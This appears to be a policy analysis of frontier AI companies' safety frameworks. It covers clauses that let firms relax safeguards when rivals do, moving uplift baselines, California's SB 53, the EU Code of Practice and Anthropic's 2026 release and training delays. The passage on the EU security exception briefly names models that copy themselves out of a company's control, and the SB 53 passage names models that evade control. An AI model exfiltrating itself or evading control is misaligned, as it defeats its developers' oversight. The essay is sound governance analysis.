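Biology was Anthropic's main example of an ambiguous threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. Even a large laboratory trial gave unclear results, and such trials take so long that better models are available before they finish. Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it complained that its uncertainty was a weak basis for asking other companies and governments to act.

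Critics can reply that the precaution worked. Uncertainty explains why others found the old thresholds unpersuasive, but not why Anthropic should no longer stop if its own safeguards are inadequate. The 2026 policy is also subject to this uncertainty, since its duties to delay depend on a threshold that METR and Anthropic could not confidently place even with access to internal data.

Anthropic's point about governments is stronger. Karnofsky had expected such frameworks to work mainly by building support for regulation. If a company paused at a threshold and a government responded by regulating every company, the pause could be short and still achieve a great deal. In February 2026, Anthropic saw a political climate that favoured competitiveness and economic growth over safety. In that climate, Anthropic would have been more likely to lose its position by pausing, without changing what its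 competitors did. This is a good reason not to expect much from a lone pause, though a company that stopped selling its best model might have drawn more attention from governments than any report could.

One example of a requirement said to be impossible is the strictest level on RAND's security scale, which aims to stop the most capable state attackers. Anthropic cites RAND's view that this is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so that they were easy to satisfy, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

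Anthropic was right to reject that option, but a company can keep a promise to pause even when nobody can meet the safeguard standard, because it only has to pause. The promise was written for exactly the case where the safeguards do not exist. Anthropic's actual argument was that an open-ended pause would sacrifice too much and do little good while others continued. That may be true, but it depends on how competitors behave and what Anthropic's presence at the frontier achieves. Anthropic gave up the promise before it had faced such a choice, so it had not learned how much it would have to sacrifice to keep it.

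GovAI cautiously supported the rewrite. It thought it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. It valued the Roadmap and the Risk Reports for their transparency, although both still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. This defence is persuasive if Anthropic would have broken the old promise anyway. If there was a reasonable chance that Anthropic would have kept the promise, the rewrite gave up some protection in exchange for better information.

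GovAI also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding comparable reports. Evidence of this is limited so far. OpenAI and Google had already added their language on competitors in 2025, so Anthropic's rewrite cannot have caused those changes, though it may make them harder to reverse.

The argument resumed in October, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic. He wrote that version 3 had abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also cited its huge purchases of computing power, its heavy use of AI to speed up AI research, and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Appendix A requires Anthropic to delay when it is ahead, but a company that believes it must lead in order to make AI safe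 will be reluctant to give up any of its lead.

According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered with his own list, which included very aggressive filtering of biology requests, delaying the Mythos model, supporting California's AI safety law and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that these choices cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

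The filtering and the Mythos delay on Amodei's list are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts losses when its leaders think it should. But the list doesn't address Calvin's complaint that the policy no longer requires Anthropic to accept them. Anthropic's record makes future caution more likely, but competitors and governments can't tell from it when Anthropic would stop, and that caution may not survive new leaders or pressure from shareholders.

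Amodei (2026) came closer to an unconditional promise in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he added, in a sentence that does not mention competitors, that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic's policy contains no equivalent, and in the cases that Appendix A leaves open, it still commits the company only to "strongly consider" a pause.

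## Danger thresholds that shift when rivals release models

A framework's danger thresholds can depend on rivals' releases even if no clause mentions rivals. Developers often count a model as dangerous only if it adds substantially to what people can already do. If that baseline includes other companies' models, a rival's release can raise it, so that the developer's next model adds less and counts as less dangerous.

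OpenAI's clause at least requires the company to acknowledge publicly when it relaxes its safeguards because of a rival. When a rival's release shifts the baseline instead, the company has nothing to acknowledge, because its model never reaches the threshold for stronger safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how a developer can either fix the baseline at a point in time or measure what its model adds to everything now available. The Forum treats the choice as an open question.

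### How small steps add up

Suppose, using invented numbers, that novices who attempt a step towards a biological weapon succeed 5 percent of the time without AI and 20 percent of the time with a rival's model. A developer tests its new model and finds that novices using it succeed 22 percent of the time. The new model's uplift, meaning the improvement it brings, is 17 percentage points compared with no AI but only 2 compared with the rival's model. If the developer considers 10 points dangerous, the same test result puts the model over the threshold when the baseline is no AI, but not when it is the rival's model.

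Now suppose two more models follow, and each developer compares its own with the best one already available.

| Model | Success rate | Uplift on the fixed baseline (no AI) | Uplift on the moving baseline (best existing model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's model | 20% | 15 points | 15 points |
| First new model | 22% | 17 points | 2 points |
| Second new model | 28% | 23 points | 6 points |
| Third new model | 35% | 30 points | 7 points |

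All four models need safeguards under the fixed baseline, but the three new ones don't under the moving baseline, even though together they raise the success rate by 15 points, as much as the rival's model did alone. If 1,000 novices a year attempted the task, 50 would succeed without AI, 200 with the rival's model and 350 with the third new model. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of gradual escalation "risk creep".

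More frequent releases make each step smaller, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could develop and deploy better models more often than ever. A company that includes its own previous model in the baseline could produce every step in the table without any releases from rivals.

Small steps are also harder to detect. A trial needs about 60 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 5 and 22 percent at the usual level of statistical significance, but about 6,500 in each group to detect the difference between 20 and 22 percent. A developer that compared its model with the rival's in a trial of ordinary size would probably find no statistically significant difference, and might wrongly conclude that its model gave no significant uplift.

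### Meta's 2025 thresholds

The clearest case of a moving baseline is Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, dated 3 February 2025. The framework starts from six catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological and chemical weapons to people with little skill. It describes threat scenarios, or ways an attacker might cause these outcomes, and rates a model by how much it helps carry out those scenarios.

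Meta rates a model Critical, and stops developing it, if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk. It rates a model High if the model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out. Meta does not release a High model unless it can reduce the risk to Moderate.

Meta's glossary defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome. A model is Critical if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Under a literal reading, no model meets this test if another model can do the same thing. Suppose Meta and a rival each have a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon. The novice could succeed with either model, so if both companies applied Meta's test, neither model would be Critical, even though the novice would fail if both companies withheld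 their models.

The High level might not cover such a model either. Meta reserves it for models that do not enable any scenario, so a model that enables one, but not uniquely, fits neither definition. Meta would presumably have to classify it by the amount of uplift. Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with a control group that has only "existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". If those resources include an equally good model from a rival, the measured uplift would be close to zero and Meta's model could count as Moderate. Meta also thought the science of evaluation was too weak to give definitive numerical measures of uplift, so it left the final assessment to senior decision-makers.

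A rival's release could even lead Meta to drop a danger from its framework. The framework included only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that existing tools and resources did not yet make possible at the same scale, for the same kind of attacker or at the same cost. Meta also wrote that it might remove outcomes that no longer met its criteria. If a rival released a model that let unskilled people make known chemical weapons, that outcome would become possible with existing tools. On a literal reading, Meta could then stop testing for it, even though the danger would now be real.

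The framework's scope also depended on rivals' models. The introduction applied it to forthcoming models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones, but the glossary covered only those that exceed them. Under either definition, a new Meta model could be more dangerous than all of Meta's earlier models and still fall outside the framework because other companies had more advanced ones.

Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, a critique by an advocacy group, commended Meta for publishing the document but objected to "subtle language" that narrowed its thresholds. It singled out the phrase "uniquely enable" and found "uniquely" unclear. Meta's reason for its approach was that a dangerous capability alone does not show that a model would enable harm. That is reasonable, but it does not justify "uniquely", because a model can enable a great deal of harm even if another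 model could have done so instead.

Meta does not seem to have used the literal reading to narrow its list of dangers. When it revised the framework in 2026, it kept all six outcomes, though it reworded five.

### What Meta changed in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Meta replaced this text with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta called it "significantly updated and more rigorous" in its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). This is mostly true of the baselines.

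The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which means being "a material factor" in the outcome. Two models can both be material factors, so Meta's model can now meet the test even if a rival's is equally capable. The old phrase remains only in one of the criteria for rating a model Critical. Meta also relabelled its response to Critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and its response to High ones from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The 2025 version had also let Meta proceed once it had reduced the risk to Moderate, although its labels sounded much stricter.

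Meta now calls an outcome net new if nobody can bring it about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". A careless rival can therefore no longer remove a danger from the framework by releasing a model. Regardless of how far ahead its rivals are, Meta also covers any model it trains with at least 10^26 computing operations, and any model likely to be as advanced as one it has already judged dangerous without safeguards.

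Some of Meta's tests now assess a model without comparing it to other companies' models. In cybersecurity, Meta begins with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate is below 75 percent in every category, its risk rating stays at Moderate or lower.

Rivals' releases can still affect other results. Meta kept "existing AI models" in its description of the control group for uplift studies. One of its harder cyber tests measures whether a model can automate a step that is a "current bottleneck" for attackers. If a rival's model has already removed that bottleneck, the step may no longer count.

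For several cyber threats, Meta compares the attacker's cost or time with what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". The phrase most naturally means a world without advanced AI. But the glossary defines Frontier AI as a model "that we are developing for deployment", which would exclude Meta's own models from the comparison but not its rivals'. Meta probably intended the natural meaning, since it fits the new definition of "net new", but the difference is large enough that it should correct the wording.

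Meta has made its use of comparisons easier to check. It promises that each covered release will come with a report explaining the risk level it assigned and giving test results for comparable models. If Meta rated a model as Moderate mainly because a rival's model was equally capable, outsiders would have a reasonable chance of noticing.

### Baselines without a date

According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), most published biosafety thresholds compare a model with other available resources. Some comparison is unavoidable, because a model that repeats a school textbook adds no danger. But it matters whether the developer specifies which resources count, and as of what date.

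Under Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, a model reaches the threshold for weapons of mass destruction if it gives "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or existing tools, "such as internet search". The framework does not fix a date for this baseline. The example suggests a baseline without chatbots, but a rival's chatbot is also an existing tool in the ordinary sense.

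xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) uses availability to decide which requests a model may answer. xAI wrote that it may allow answers to otherwise restricted requests about mass violence if the information is "already readily and easily available, including by an internet search". The company took a different approach in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June. There xAI asks whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, and its rules for that decision do not mention other companies' models.

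A baseline of internet search can also rise, because search engines now show answers written by AI. A person who uses only a search engine in 2026 may therefore be getting help from a language model. Unless the developer ties the baseline to a fixed date, it will gradually rise as AI models improve, even if the developer excludes rivals' chatbots from it.

### The fixed dates of OpenAI and Anthropic

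OpenAI said its criteria draw partly on Meta's framework, and its "net new" test is close to Meta's 2025 wording. But OpenAI's test uses a world without frontier AI as its baseline. Tools "available as of 2021" are only an example of that baseline, whereas the High threshold for biology and chemistry explicitly uses 2021 as its baseline.

Anthropic's baseline includes AI models, but only those available by a fixed date. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace a leading specialist whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with "only the best AI models as of 2023", so a rival's 2026 model cannot raise the baseline.

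Anthropic's threshold for known weapons used to refer to the online resources of 2023, but version 3.4 of its policy gives no date. Whether a model would "significantly help" a novice could therefore depend on what other help the novice has. This matters little for now, because Anthropic already applies the safeguards for that threshold and promises not to weaken them.

Fixed dates have practical problems that get worse with time. A tester can limit a control group to the tools of 2021, but can't make its members forget what they have since learned from chatbots. Dangerous information can also become easier to find for reasons unrelated to AI, and a model that only repeats it would still seem to give uplift. Once every good model has crossed a fixed threshold, it no longer separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. Developers then need a higher threshold as well, such as OpenAI's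 Critical level.

### The case for a moving baseline

Safeguards can block legitimate uses even when they prevent no harm. In the invented example, suppose the developer of the first new model added filters that stopped it from helping novices at all. The novices would go back to the rival's model, and their success rate would fall from 22 to 20 percent. The filters would prevent 20 successes in every 1,000 attempts, but they would also refuse some legitimate questions from doctors, students and vaccine researchers. If the rival then improved its model so that novices using it succeeded 22 percent of the time, the filters would prevent no successes and would still refuse those questions.

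The Frontier Model Forum also warns that fixed baselines could hold a developer back if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. How much weight this deserves depends on the harm. Twenty successful attempts would be tolerable for the sake of convenience if the task were picking locks, but not if each could kill thousands of people.

The argument also assumes that attackers can use the rival's model as tested. Suppose the 20 percent success rate came from a version without filters, and novices manage only 7 percent with the version the rival sells. An unfiltered new model at 22 percent would then raise novices' success rate by 15 percentage points, not 2. Meta, for example, usually tests its own models before adding safeguards, but does not specify whether the existing models in a control group would have theirs. A developer should compare its planned release with the product attackers can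 get. Good safeguards at other companies would then keep the baseline low, although a single company with poor safeguards could raise it for everyone.

A developer can account for rivals' models without letting them affect whether it classifies its own model as dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between thresholds that identify a dangerous ability and those that determine whether a model is safe enough to release with its safeguards. A developer could use a fixed baseline for the first kind and consider other models only for the second, roughly as OpenAI does. The 22 percent model would then count as dangerous, and the developer would have to explain why weaker safeguards were good enough. Anthropic requires such an explanation for decisions based on marginal risk, at least when it considers the overall risk high.

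This alone would not prevent risk creep, since a company could accept the same argument at every release. But each time, someone would have to make the argument while considering the total risk. A limit on the total would be stronger. If developers agreed not to release any model that raised novices' success rate above 25 percent, the second new model would need safeguards even though it adds only 6 percentage points. The real equivalent of that 25 percent would be hard to measure, because estimates of severe AI risks are still mostly qualitative.

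### Open models and releases that nobody can undo

Marginal risk became central to the debate over open models, whose weights anyone can download. In 2023 and 2024, critics warned that such models could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Defenders replied that the proper comparison was with what people could already do using search engines and closed models. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed this argument into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked researchers to establish the existing risk and defences before estimating what an open model adds. They also found that the research at the time was insufficient to show how much risk open models added, so their method did not show that those models were safe.

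Meta had a direct interest in how its danger threshold was defined, because it had published the weights of its Llama models and said in its 2025 framework that it intended to keep releasing models openly. Doing so would have been much harder if the test were only whether a model could help an attacker, rather than whether the model was essential to the attack.

The case for letting a baseline move is strongest when a rival has published its model's weights, because nobody can recall them. If an open model gives novices a 20 percent chance of success, that help will remain available whatever other developers do. The owner of a closed model can still strengthen its safeguards or withdraw it, which would lower the baseline. A developer that had published its own weights in the meantime could not restore its safeguards.

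A developer could therefore count open models as part of the baseline but leave out closed ones with poor safeguards. The terms Meta and Amazon use, "existing AI models" and "existing tools", don't separate the two. Even with this distinction, developers should be most careful about releasing the first open model with a dangerous ability, because that release would permanently raise the baseline for every developer whose baseline moves.

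## Whether the law lets a company relax because a rival did

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer can lower its safeguards because a rival has none, if its own published framework allows this or it amends the framework. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, is stricter. A company that signs it must find the risk from its own model acceptable before going ahead, with no exception for careless rivals. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, appears to resemble California's law.

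### California's SB 53

SB 53 places its main duties on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how they handle ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, and any criteria for updating the framework.

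Under the act, a company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards and then has to follow them. The act does not prohibit the release of a dangerous model. A company that breaks its own rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. Even for the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the penalty.

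A company may also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the act does not define "material modification". The act also does not require the company to publish the new text before acting on it. On a literal reading, a company could amend its framework and weaken its filters on 1 March, then publish the amendment on 31 March, and until then outsiders would be judging it by the old framework.

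### How a clause turns a retreat into compliance

Suppose companies A and B both promise in their frameworks to block requests for help with biological weapons. B's framework adds that it may remove its filters if a rival releases a comparable model without them. A rival then does so, and both A and B remove their filters.

A has broken its own framework, and the Attorney General can sue. A could have avoided this by amending the framework first, but it would then have had to publish a justification. B has created the same danger, but it has followed its framework because its relaxing clause allowed the retreat. B hasn't changed the text, so it doesn't have to publish a justification.

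B might not have to report the change in any other way. The act requires a company to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, but each company describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. B could argue that it removed a separate filter and did not modify the model.

Legal enforcement can also make a clause more demanding. If OpenAI's 2025 clause were part of a framework that California enforces, OpenAI would have a legal duty to confirm the rival's conduct, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the rival. The Attorney General would struggle to prove that OpenAI had not been "rigorous" enough, but could easily prove that it had not acknowledged the adjustment. B's clause has no such conditions, so the Attorney General would have nothing to enforce. A company that expects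 to use a clause therefore has a legal reason to write it loosely.

### Duties that no framework can remove

SB 53 limits how far a company can use rivals' models to argue that a risk falls outside the law. The act covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must give expert-level help with weapons, carry out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The act excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form, but only if that information is available "from a source other than a foundation model".

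A company cannot exclude a danger merely because a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions, since the chatbot runs on a foundation model. Meta's 2025 framework left room for such an exclusion. If somebody copied the chatbot's answers onto a public website, however, the danger might be excluded, because a website is not a foundation model. The definition also determines only which risks a company must address in its framework and reports, and the company still decides how much of that risk to accept.

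Several other duties apply regardless of what a company writes in its framework. The table lists them alongside the equivalent duties for companies that sign the EU Code.

| Duty | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Review the framework | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, and sooner if there is reason to think it has become inadequate |
| Explain changes | Publish material changes and a justification within 30 days | Record how and why the framework changed, and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days |
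| Report on a new model | Publish a summary of the risk assessments by the time of release | Give the AI Office a full report by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company provides an interim report with its detailed justification without delay |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
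| Keep risk acceptable | No such duty | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable |

California's act also prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, though it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If B announced that removing its filters added almost no risk because attackers were already using the rival's model, it would need reasonable grounds for that claim.

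The act also protects employees who assess or manage these risks when they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the company has broken no rule. An employee at B could therefore report the missing filters even though B's framework allowed their removal. Such a report is probably the authorities' best chance of learning about the removal.

### The EU Code of Practice

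The Code is voluntary, and a company can comply with the AI Act in other ways. But a company that refuses to sign still has to assess and mitigate its models' systemic risks, the EU's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. The European Commission starts enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the penalties could be far larger than California's.

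Signatories promise to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. Otherwise they must reduce the risk, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then assess it again. Under this rule, company B could justify removing its filters only by showing that its own model was acceptably safe without them, even if a clause in its framework allowed the removal.

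B would still choose its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Code requires it to define measurable risk levels based on what a model can do, leave a safety margin and justify the result. The Code also suggests that companies gather market analyses of other models' capabilities, and requires them to consider the information they gather. It does not specify whether a dangerous rival model should make a company more or less cautious, so B could try to write a criterion that accepts a risk if its model adds little to what attackers already have.

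That criterion would be hard to defend. Under the Code, B assesses the risk from its model rather than the marginal risk, meaning how much the model adds to existing risk, and signatories agree to interpret the text in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The European Commission's AI Office would also see B's unredacted reasoning. But the Code does not expressly rule out an argument from marginal risk, so it is unsettled how strictly the AI Office will treat one.

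### Where the Code does count other companies' models

The clearest exception concerns security. A signatory does not have to meet the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reason is that a thief has little use for a weaker model when a better one is free. The exception applies only to security, so the company still needs filters and other safeguards against misuse.

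A competitor-contingent rule makes sense here, since nobody can recall published weights. But that reason doesn't justify the whole exception. The security commitment also protects against insiders and models that copy themselves out of a company's control, and a better open model does little to reduce those dangers. The Code also compares the two models' capabilities as a whole. A model could be worse than an open one at most tasks but better at biology, and the text doesn't make clear whether it would be exempt.

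A company that copies this exception into its own framework has to word it carefully. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, requires robust security for models "whose capabilities are not inferior to those of at least one" open model. METR presumably meant the same rule as the Code. But the sentence literally covers any model at least as capable as the weakest open one, which would include almost every advanced model. A company that adopted this sentence would have to comply with it in California.

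The Code also requires less work for a model that is about as safe as a "safe reference model", but a careless rival's model would rarely qualify as the reference. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the company needs detailed knowledge of the reference model. The Code assumes this knowledge only for the company's own models and for others where the company has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. There must also be no reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that has shown its Opus model is safe and could then apply similar safeguards to its smaller Sonnet model.

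If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or meet the full requirements. The three companies' clauses for relaxing safeguards set no comparable deadline for restoring them. A drafter could easily add one, for example by requiring a company to restore its filters within six months of a rival installing good ones.

Other parts of the Code can require more of a company because of what happens elsewhere. A serious incident involving a similar model can require a signatory to reassess its framework, even if another company made the model. Signatories also promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines by the forefront of research and practice. A careful rival can therefore raise the standard, and it does not fall because other rivals are careless. This resembles a matching clause, but it does not depend on all close competitors being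 careful, as Anthropic's does.

Rivals' progress could still take a model out of these rules without making it any safer, because the AI Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. For now, the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk. The chapter's lead drafters expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass that threshold. They urged the Commission to narrow the scope to the frontier. That would spare companies with less advanced models, but make the scope depend more on how fast the leaders advance.

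### New York's RAISE Act

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a limit that SB 53 lacks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that would bring it closer to SB 53. The final version appears to have dropped the limit and to rely, as California does, on the company's own framework. If so, a clause that lets a company relax because a rival did would work in New York much as it does in California. The maximum penalty announced at signing was $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

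The original limit would not have settled the question either. A company could have argued that releasing a model poses no unreasonable risk when attackers already have an equally capable one. A court would have had to decide whether "unreasonable risk" meant absolute or marginal risk.

### Separate documents for regulators

OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, as its framework for SB 53. The document also serves as the public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps under the EU Code. The document contains no competitor-contingent clause. OpenAI writes that it does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards "sufficiently minimize risk".

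The clause in OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its safeguards therefore gives it no obvious legal protection. If OpenAI used that clause, it would still have to show that it had followed the governance framework. The governance framework also covers smaller disasters, with a threshold of about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, compared with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage in the Preparedness Framework.

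But OpenAI may not need a competitor clause in the legal document, because the document leaves it plenty of discretion. The document does not define an acceptable level of risk, and OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Its risk assessments can draw on market analyses and "insights from other deployed models". If OpenAI accepted more risk because a rival's model was already available, an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken the framework. OpenAI's clearest promise to stop, which is to halt development of a Critical model until suitable safeguards exist, is in the voluntary text, where it is harder to enforce, and has no explicit equivalent in the legal document.

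The voluntary text may have legal force. OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could therefore argue that the Preparedness Framework counts as one, although OpenAI has designated the other document. Even if that argument failed, the rule against misleading statements covers statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI could break that rule by claiming to follow the Preparedness Framework after secretly abandoning part of it.

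Anthropic separates its documents in a similar way. It calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and writes that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements" but is not meant to cover every legal obligation. Where a law such as SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by specific thresholds, Anthropic addresses the requirements in "separate compliance frameworks". The legal force of its competitor-related commitments therefore depends largely on whether those frameworks include them.

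If Anthropic left these clauses out of its compliance framework, it could not use a competitor's weak safeguards as an excuse for breaking that framework, unless the framework had its own exception. But California probably could not enforce Anthropic's duty to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead. The public would benefit from including that duty because it holds Anthropic to stricter conduct. Regulators should therefore want companies to leave out clauses that let them relax safeguards, but include matching clauses and promises to delay.

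### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Competition law could make it hard for companies to solve the problem together. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, but exempts some that bring sufficient benefits to consumers. If four developers agreed to delay their next models by six months, they would be agreeing to withhold products from customers.

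Safety concerns might not be enough to justify a joint delay. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they needed a ban on competitive bidding to protect the public from unsafe work. The case for a joint delay is stronger in one respect, because an unsafe AI model could harm many people who never bought it. Companies could defend a shared testing standard more easily than a shared delay, since they would still compete on price, quality and release dates. The law on agreed pauses in AI development is unsettled.

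A condition that each company writes alone is much safer, because US law requires an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct by itself does not suggest one. Google can read OpenAI's clause and write something similar without agreeing to anything. The law is less clear if companies publicly offer to delay on condition that named rivals do the same, and the rivals accept. An authority could treat that exchange as an agreement, particularly if the companies also talked privately.

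In some cases, Anthropic must delay only if it has strong evidence about its competitors' models and safeguards, and the most direct way to get this evidence is to ask them. But release dates and the abilities of unreleased models are commercially sensitive, and rivals who exchange this information privately invite suspicion that they are coordinating. An independent evaluator could reduce this risk by inspecting each company separately and reporting only whether its safeguards meet a published standard.

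Agreements to keep safeguards low can be illegal too. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. Two AI developers that agreed not to exceed each other's safeguards could face a similar case. A developer that weakens its safeguards on its own, under a relaxing clause, probably would not, even if the public ended up with the same protection.

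The AI safety rules do not remove these risks. SB 53's duties do not relieve anyone of obligations under other laws. The European Commission's chapter encourages companies to share testing methods and agree to exchange safety information, but only in compliance with EU law. Neither text gives companies an exemption for agreeing to slow down.

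## What the companies did in 2026 when caution cost them ground

Anthropic and OpenAI each held back models or paused training several times in 2026. Neither company, nor Google, is known to have lowered a safeguard and publicly cited a rival as the reason. Most of the pauses followed an incident or an alarming test result, but Anthropic acted without an incident at least twice, when it kept its Mythos models off general sale for about four months and when it put off training its next model. Both companies' leaders also offered to slow down further, but they made the larger steps depend on competitors or governments.

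### Holding back without an incident

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June because of their cyberattack capabilities. Until then, it offered them only to a limited set of partners for cyberdefence. Amodei gave this account in an October reply to Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reproduces. He wrote that releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational", and that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. The delay allowed many companies to secure their systems before such models became widely available.

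Competitors kept launching models in the meantime, including OpenAI, which deployed its first model with High cyber capability in February. But if Amodei is right about the lead, Anthropic's delay denied attackers a capability they could not yet get elsewhere, and Anthropic could hardly have used the argument from marginal risk to justify releasing the model earlier. The episode is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic will accept a loss while it is ahead, but weak evidence of what it would do with a careless rival close behind. Appendix A of its policy did not require the delay, since Anthropic had not designated any model as highly capable.

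In the autumn Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

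Anthropic used at least some of the time for safety work. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for part of the delay.

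Google was releasing models quickly at the time. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Amodei's proposals, counted four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic was still releasing products too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, lists Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic therefore lost little ground from the training delay in 2026. Most of the loss will come when its next model arrives late.

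Anthropic took two other steps that could make it lose ground sooner. Global News reported that Anthropic had delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. According to Freedom Bunker, the pause will last until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse.

### What Anthropic told investors

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The best answer to this is in the share prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its shares began trading on 19 November.

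According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. The disclosure appeared among the risk factors, which warn investors what could hurt the business. Anthropic also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue.

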